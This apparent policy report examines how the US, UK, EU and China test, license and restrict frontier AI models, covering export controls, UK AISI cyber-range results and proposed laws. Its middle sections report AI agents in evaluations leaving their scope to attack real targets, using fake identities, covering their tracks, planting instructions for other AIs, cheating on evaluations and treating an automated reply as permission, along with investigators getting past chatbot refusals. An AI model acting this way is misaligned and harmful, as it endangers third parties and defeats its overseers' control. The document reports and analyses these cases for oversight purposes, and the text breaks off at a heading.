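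The case also shows that the United States can impose a literal licence requirement. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed advance permission to give foreigners access to Fable 5. The government could refuse, and going ahead without permission was punishable. Although the requirement applied only to foreigners, in practice it determined whether anyone could use the model.

The order is weaker evidence of how the government treats developers in general. Officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the order to celebrate having thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6, so its concern about hacking was not limited to Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, rather than an order backed by criminal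 penalties like Anthropic's. Hostility towards Anthropic may explain the difference, as may the timing, since officials could no longer ask for a cautious launch once Fable 5 was on sale.

Anthropic has kept releasing models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a further successor. But the company now operates under different terms, having promised the government in June expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic calls some of this a continuation of earlier work and might have offered all of it anyway, but it made the promises while the government was deciding whether its main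 product could return.

### The five questions

Government testers examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the more important decision was the export-control order, which came three days after the launch. The order was in effect a recall, and then a licence for the model's return.

The government's order stopped Fable 5 because the model runs only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. The same order would not have recalled an open-weight model.

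Defying the order could have led to criminal charges. None of the earlier testing agreements carried a comparable threat, and even the Pentagon's blacklisting had left Anthropic free to sell to the public. Anthropic openly disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours.

Anthropic did not know the criteria before the order, and they remained vague after it ended. The members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether the dangerous capability was unique to Anthropic's models, and what would persuade him to restore access. His final letter answers none of these questions. It allows the department to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but doesn't define either condition.

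Anthropic could have applied for a licence or sued, but it chose to negotiate. Spencer Fane points out that the final letter does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal if the government acts again. Customers had even less recourse, since businesses that had paid for Fable 5 had no part in the negotiations and had to wait to learn when it would return.

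## The UK AI Security Institute and the American request to go first

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from British government testers until American agencies had examined them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had no legal power to require access. For almost three years it had tested frontier models that companies provided voluntarily.

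### How UK AISI got its access

UK AISI can't compel a company to share a model. Giving it that power would require legislation, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

The institute makes up for some of this with money and expertise. It is the best-funded government body of its kind in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Published comparisons with CAISI's $10 million imply an annual budget of very roughly $60–80 million. By February 2024 the institute had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and by May it had more than 30 researchers and plans for an office in San Francisco, near the companies whose models it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector.

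The institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending their networks. The NCSC helps the institute design realistic cyber tests and turns the results into public advice.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have voluntary agreements with the institute. Google DeepMind expanded its agreement in December 2025 with a new research memorandum. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced an agreement with the company. According to AISI, its agreement with Microsoft covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI risks.

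A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that promises of access can be vague about timing. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google had released the model in March, published details of its safety tests weeks later, and reportedly gave UK AISI access only after the release. The company replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by UK AISI and other outside testers. This doesn't answer the complaint about timing, because UK AISI can also check models after release.

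### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

UK AISI's best-known tests in 2026 measured how well models could attack a whole network without human help. The institute runs them on cyber ranges, networks of virtual computers set up to resemble those of a real organisation. On a range, a model has to carry out many steps in sequence and recover from its mistakes, whereas the hacking puzzles the institute used in 2024 tested one skill at a time.

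The Last Ones is a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and GPT-5.5 later became the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-step attacks. In the table below, the scores for The Last Ones come from reports of UK AISI's results. The website Tech Jack Solutions, which relayed them, warned that it could not check them against the institute's own page. The scores for Zero Energy, a much harder range, come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

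| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview may well have been better than the April one, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by this much almost one time in five by chance.

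UK AISI's results on Zero Energy, published on 1 December, are much clearer. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its defences. Its designers did not plant a route in, so the model had to find one they did not know about. The model started on a machine with network access but no login details. To succeed, it had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research part of the network.

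The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reported that one run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI had planned to use the range for months, but its director, Henry de Zoete, said the models got past the defences as soon as the institute tested them.

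The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. It had also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it did not work properly on the simulated machines. A faulty router setting gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to break in to reach. This fault matters most for interpreting the result, because the test measured what the models could do from inside the network, not whether they could get in. UK AISI plans to test starting from inside and outside the network separately in the next version.

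On the other hand, the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when UK AISI published its findings, with stricter safeguards than the tested version. The government responded by trying to strengthen defences. The NCSC told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It advised them to take systems off the internet if they didn't need to be there, and to fix security flaws within hours instead of days.

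The institute's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They saw no reliable proof that these methods would work for more powerful systems.

### The incident of July 2026

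UK AISI's tests have also put outsiders at risk. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran one cyber evaluation 122 times across seven frontier models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. In 10 of those runs, agents left the exercise and acted against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*.

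In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that real people use. Such a supply-chain attack can be very damaging because everyone who installs the software also installs the attacker's code. The agent invented several online identities and used them to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the change. After someone publicly called out the activity, the agent edited its earlier messages and considered starting again under a new name. A human reviewer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

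Agents also sent real people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. Another left public messages offering to work with agents on the same challenge, and it left login details that agents in later runs found and used. CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens another agent had left on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to recover accounts with them.

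The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. UK AISI says the most serious attempts failed, although some actions had limited real-world effects.

The agents could do this without breaking out of anything because UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so that they could find and use their own tools as a real attacker would. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network access, but he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that choice and the missing classifiers.

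His criticism is fair, particularly because the institute already had reasons to be careful. In April it had described how an agent in one of its sandboxes, the isolated environments testers use, worked out which organisation was running it and who one of its operators was. On 21 July, four days before the tests began, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

But restricting access makes the tests less realistic. An agent that can't download tools or look up documentation may score lower than one working for a criminal. UK AISI has accepted this limitation for now. By October it had tightened the security of its evaluations, though it acknowledged that work remained, and it ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

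The incident could also make it harder for government testers to get the access they need. OpenAI announced a review of its third-party testing procedures, focused on higher-risk evaluations. Developers have good reason to hesitate before giving any tester, including a government, a model without safeguards if the tester might let it attack strangers. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar accidents in their own evaluations that year, so testing the models only in-house would not have removed the risk.

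### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated world

UK AISI used what it learned from the incident to build a safer test. It put agents in a simulation with fake versions of outside software projects and their developers to see whether the agents would attack targets beyond the scope of their task. The institute ran this test on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release on 3 September and published the results on 28 September.

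GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack in this test and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but Astra succeeded in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra deceived developers with false identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

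These figures don't show how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. Its cyber classifiers were off, and OpenAI designed the standard safeguards to block this behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

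The institute considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may behave better than it otherwise would because it thinks someone is testing it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The July incident is useful evidence because it shows that at least some models try similar attacks on real people.

### The American request

The dispute with Washington became public while UK AISI was preparing to publish the Astra results. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The same White House office had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June, and its head had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

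A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with US partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as explaining that the developers are "American companies" and that the government had treated every new frontier model this way. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, so Politico's sources are not the only evidence for it.

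Anthropic had already kept one model from the institute. On 1 September, it released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that month that UK AISI did not have the model, and that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States did. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

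It is less certain which other models the request kept from UK AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to these launches and said Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Neither company confirmed this. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

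The British government avoided criticising Washington in public. It said UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could deal with the risks of AI alone. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

The American official described the request as established policy. The earlier British tests are consistent with this, since UK AISI could have tested Astra before its release even if American agencies had gone first. But going second could leave UK AISI with little or no time before a launch, because nothing obliges a company to wait for it. Once a model is on sale, UK AISI can use it as any customer does, but it may lack the version without safeguards and the internal details that made its earlier work so effective.

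The United States understandably wants to protect its own systems first. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, every extra copy without safeguards is another that someone could steal or misuse. UK AISI's July incident had just shown that even a competent tester can lose control of such a model, although the official gave a different reason for the policy.

However, the request makes more sense when applied to customers than to an ally's testers. Giving UK AISI a model does not put it on the market, and Britain has many of the same software flaws to repair. In April 2024 the two countries' institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. A second team also finds problems that the first one misses. OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI with several discoveries in their 2026 safety documents, and UK AISI published the finding about Astra's supply-chain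 attacks.

The companies had to choose whether to displease the British or the US government. In June the US government had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, whereas British officials could only complain.

### Has access resumed?

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its policy. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* repeats The Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together.

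Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story.

The announcement about Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that the dispute had ended, because the White House reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan did not name all the models under evaluation.

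The evidence is better for OpenAI, which says UK AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. The institute therefore again had early access to at least one of OpenAI's strongest models. There is no similar public confirmation for Anthropic. All three models in the Zero Energy results came from OpenAI, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions other developers' models only as ones the institute expects to test in future. It is unclear whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1.

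Narayan was very confident about testing the latest generation of models but more cautious about what might follow. He told Bloomberg that a country dependent on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

As a fallback, UK AISI can download open-weight models without asking anyone. In July it found that two of the leading open-weight models were as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It could therefore study roughly the same level of capability without American consent, but only months after the closed models had reached customers, which would be of little use for early warning.

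Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. It already produces Inspect, a free software toolkit for running AI evaluations that several other national institutes use, including in the US. They suggest that it also help set requirements that the country's accreditation service could use to certify British testing firms. This would give the institute influence that the White House couldn't interrupt with a request to two companies. But the certified firms would also depend on developers for access to the strongest models.

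### The five questions

UK AISI often tests models before release, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But it did not get Mythos 5.1 in time to do so, and it reportedly received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after launch. The developer decides whether to give the institute early access, and in September 2026 the White House also tried to influence that decision.

The British government cannot use the institute to stop or delay a release. The American request concerned who could examine a model and when, and it did not stop any release. A developer could launch a model on schedule while the British testers were still waiting for it.

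A company that refuses UK AISI faces no legal penalty in Britain, but it risks bad publicity, like Google's in 2025, and loses the help of some very good testers. Ignoring the American request was not illegal either, but after the events of June a developer had much more reason to fear the consequences.

UK AISI describes many of its tests and publishes scores, but it has set no score at which a company should hold back a model. The White House published no criteria for completing an American review, so neither the companies nor the British testers could tell how long they would wait.

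UK AISI doesn't approve or refuse releases, so developers have no decision to appeal. The institute also had no formal way to challenge the American request, and Britain had to resolve the matter through diplomacy.

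## Testing powers written into law

Developers give UK AISI access to new models voluntarily, and a White House request was reportedly enough to interrupt that access. The European Union and China have laws that let regulators demand information about an AI product and take it off the market. In China, a public chatbot also can't lawfully launch until the regulator has accepted its safety file. Members of the US Congress have proposed several bills that would require testing before release.

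### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will.

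The developer must then test the model, partly by trying to make it fail or misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's weights, according to the news site Arab48, whereas open-weight models reportedly fall outside the White House framework.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it meets the same legal duties. Signatories agree to send the Commission a report on a new model's risks around the time they put the model on the market.

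Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This goes a little further than the Act's article on these models, which requires evaluations but doesn't say outsiders must do them. The code asks for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. A developer that hasn't signed it could therefore argue that its own tests are enough.

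Once a developer has tested its model and prepared the documents, it can release the model whenever it chooses, without the Commission's approval. The Commission can step in later if it thinks the tests were poor or the model is dangerous, much as the FDA can act against a dietary supplement that is already on sale.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. The law gives it three main tools:

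1. It can send a formal request for information, which sets a deadline and warns of fines for incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access, which can include the source code.
3. It can tell the developer to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

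Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) notes that even a half-true answer to a request can lead to a fine.

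The Act applies to models on the EU market, so the Commission has little power over a model that a developer offers only in the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission would not tell journalists in September which versions of the most advanced models were available in the EU.

The Commission was also still building the secure facilities it needs to test such models. Until the facilities are ready, it will probably have to rely on outside experts or on the developers' own results. CAISI, by contrast, has experienced testers but no legal power.

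### The requests so far

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

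The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secure their models, use outside evaluators, and monitor a model once it is on sale. It sent a separate set of questions, about copyright, to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some news reports combine the two sets and say that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about safety. It probably questioned far fewer about dangerous capabilities, since few companies train such advanced models.

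The Commission spoke more sharply after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. In one of them, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

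On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report doesn't help much in such cases, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

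Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said investigations could follow. The Commission has announced no fine or recall under these powers, so we don't yet know how much risk it would tolerate in a popular model before restricting it.

### Filing before launch in China

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a service must go through a security assessment and a filing procedure if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials can interpret that condition broadly enough to include most public chatbots.

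The company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), completes the filing. The application covers the model's origin, training data and capabilities, and how the company controls its output. Sabio warns foreign companies that the filing process can affect a product's design, hosting and launch date, and that some discover too late that their model can't get through it.

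Companies that build on somebody else's model may face a lighter procedure, called registration. Mondaq's guide *企业AI备案了吗？* explains which procedure applies, and its main cases are these:

| What the company does | What it normally needs |
|---|---|
| Runs a chatbot for its own staff only | Neither filing nor registration |
| Adds a model that already has a filing to its public app | Registration with the local office |
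| Runs an open-weight model without a filing as a public service | Filing |
| Substantially retrains a filed model and controls the result | Probably filing |

The last case is uncertain because no published rule specifies how much retraining makes a model count as a new one. Any country that licenses models will face the same problem, since developers keep changing their models after launch.

### What the Chinese tests measure

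China's cybersecurity standards committee described the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document that a national standard has since replaced. The company can run the tests itself or hire an outside firm. The tester asks the model at least 1,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

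Two further tests check what the model refuses. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second rule stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. CAISI and UK AISI have published nothing as definite as these pass marks.

However, the tests mostly cover different dangers. The list of risks begins with political content, such as calls to overthrow the state or threats to national unity, and goes on to discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongs. A model could do well on these tests and still be excellent at breaking into computer networks. Approval in Beijing is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe in the sense CAISI or UK AISI would mean.

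### Enforcement in China

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of April the figures were 868 and 530. That is an average of about 63 new filings a month, so the regulator is letting many products through. The announcement counts only successes, so it is unclear how many companies were refused or gave up.

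Authorities can order a company that ignores the rules to fix the problem, and can suspend its service if it refuses. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI, with missing filings among its first targets. Officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in the first phase. That figure covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many products lacked a filing.

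Mondaq's guide describes a company that added a question-and-answer feature to its product using a model that already had a filing. The company assumed the model maker's filing covered its product, but the local office disagreed and made it complete the procedure.

App stores add another check. Apple now has a page where developers can submit declarations about generative AI in apps they distribute in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). A live app or feature must display the name of the filed model it uses and a filing or launch number, so customers and competitors can spot a product that has no number.

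Though Chinese officials call the procedure a "filing", it is in practice the closest existing system to a true licence for AI, because a company needs a successful result before it may offer a public service. The requirement applies to the service rather than the model, so a company can train a model and use it internally without any filing, even if that model is more dangerous than anything on public sale.

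### State laws in the United States

Some American states have passed their own laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators dropped that ban.

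Illinois relies on audits. Auditors typically check whether a company follows its own safety rules rather than measure what its models can do, so a company with weak rules could still pass.

### Federal bills on testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, made an early proposal for compulsory federal testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over their code or weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill would ban deployment only by developers that don't comply, so a company that took part and got an alarming result could still release its model.

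Other bills would have written the existing testing centre, CAISI, into law. Committees in both chambers approved such bills in 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute, but neither bill passed. CAISI still has no statute of its own that fixes its mission, which helps explain how the administration could rename it, stop its reports and plan to move its senior staff without asking Congress. A statute would make such changes harder, even if testing stayed voluntary.

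Proposals multiplied in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June. The bill relies on independent audits and continuing safety assessments, but would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would extend to models a company uses only internally, which the Chinese filing system doesn't cover.

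In September senators discussed a "duty of care" for AI developers. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block such models and would override state AI laws. If it does override them, developers would have a single set of rules, but New York and Illinois could lose their own. The senators left for the election recess without advancing a package.

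The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model, along with information about its training and safety tests, before release and again after a substantial change. The NSA would check whether the model has serious cyber abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and could take 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

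The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so officials couldn't block it by never finishing the review. Under the June executive order, by contrast, a developer can decline to take part.

| Proposal | Check on the model | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
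| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Compulsory tests run by the Energy Department | No release for developers that don't comply |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and safety assessments | Emergency order from the commerce secretary |
| Senate draft | Proof of reasonable care on request | The government could block unsafe models |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review of up to 60 days | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

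Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework of 7 October would give civilians the main role. NIST would write safety standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would confirm before release that a developer met the standards (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Senator Mark Warner also wants NIST to lead testing. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the security clearances and capacity to replace the government. Private testers could still audit a company's controls, which requires far less secret information than testing a model's knowledge of weapons.

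None of these bills has become law, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto on their own, so a bill would need either President Trump's consent or substantial Republican support.

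### The covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by posing as ordinary users. They did not need the developers' permission. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked the GAO to find out how people could misuse such products. The office published its account of the test on 18 November.

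The GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bombing with mass casualties and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four showed some resistance, such as refusing requests, but the investigators got past it every time and obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours. They checked the resulting plans through research, site visits and expert advice, and judged them "largely viable". The GAO withheld its prompts and did not identify which chatbot produced which plan.

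IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that the plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to write the plans. MeriTalk reports that the GAO accepted three of Anthropic's criticisms: the tests captured a single moment, included too few trials for statistical significance, and could not show which chatbot was safest.

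Anthropic's most important objection was that the GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so its test can't measure how much AI helped. The GAO said the details "were not novel" and that many were available online, but claimed that with AI, work that could have taken weeks or months took hours (CBS News, *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*). The GAO didn't measure this time saving, which would be the most important finding, and told Anthropic that a controlled comparison would be useful but outside the scope of its work.

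OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. It agreed that three answers had broken its policies, but when it reran the requests on GPT-6 Astra, the model refused the prompts behind those three. Google said its models had improved since the test. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said the GAO had used paid American accounts, which SpaceXAI considers lower-risk and so moderates less strictly (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*). This is a weak defence, since an attacker can buy a subscription too.

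The study is still good evidence that a patient user could defeat the safeguards on four leading products. The GAO also tested what the public gets, and the companies couldn't prepare for it. But covert tests like this can't start until a product is on sale, so they can't give early warning.

### What Senator Hassan plans

The GAO made no recommendations, but Hassan will be able to act on its findings when she becomes chair of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in January. She has promised that one of the committee's first hearings will be about AI safety.

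Hassan wants a law barring companies from releasing a new model until they have clearly put safeguards in place against the kind of misuse the GAO found. She also wants companies to report to law enforcement anyone who attempts such misuse, according to NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). Her committee would study how to defend critical infrastructure, and Democrats intend to combine several committees' work into a single AI package.

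Hassan dismisses the companies' point about newer models because the older ones are still available. That is a fair answer to Google and OpenAI, but a rule covering only new releases wouldn't remove the older models either. She would also have to define an adequate safeguard, since requiring one that nobody can bypass would probably block every model.

### The five questions

The EU requires developers to assess a model before release but may conduct its own review afterwards. China requires providers to complete a filing before they launch a service to the public.

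The Commission can restrict or recall a model already on the EU market, though it has not yet done so. The CAC can keep a service from launching by not accepting its filing, and Chinese authorities can suspend one that launches anyway.

A large developer that defies the EU's law risks a fine of hundreds of millions of euros or more, as well as the loss of the EU market. In China, an unfiled service risks suspension, and the country's app stores and public filing numbers make it hard to hide. In practice, therefore, China's system requires services offered to the public to file before they launch, while the EU's law mainly gives regulators the power to withdraw a model after its release.

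The EU publishes developers' duties and the computing threshold that triggers them, so a developer can predict whether they will apply. It has no similar numerical threshold for deciding when a risk justifies a recall. Chinese companies have numerical pass marks, but must also guess how officials will interpret vague terms such as "social mobilisation".

A developer can challenge a Commission fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel or reduce it. Chinese law allows companies to contest many administrative decisions, but a company that sues the CAC will need the same regulator to accept its next filing.

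## Can voluntary testing become a licence

American developers do not have to file anything with the federal government before releasing a model, and none of the bills that would require a test has passed. Some observers nevertheless think an American licence already exists. Soon after the government forced Claude Fable 5 offline, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described a new precedent: "you need the government's permission to release a frontier AI model". Adam Conner made the fullest case for this view in August, for the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did.

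The argument has three premises:

1. The leading American developers submit their strongest models to government testers.
2. The government can halt a release with powers that have nothing to do with testing, and has done so.
3. A developer that refuses the government risks its contracts, its access to the market and its reputation.

Therefore, passing the government's review is becoming a condition of release.

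The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Governments hold many powers that could ruin a company, but companies don't treat every official request as a licence requirement. For the conclusion to follow, the government would also have to use its powers against a developer for skipping or failing a test, and no such case is publicly known. Fable 5 went through government testing before its launch. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request, but there are no reports that the model failed a test.

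### Who submits models

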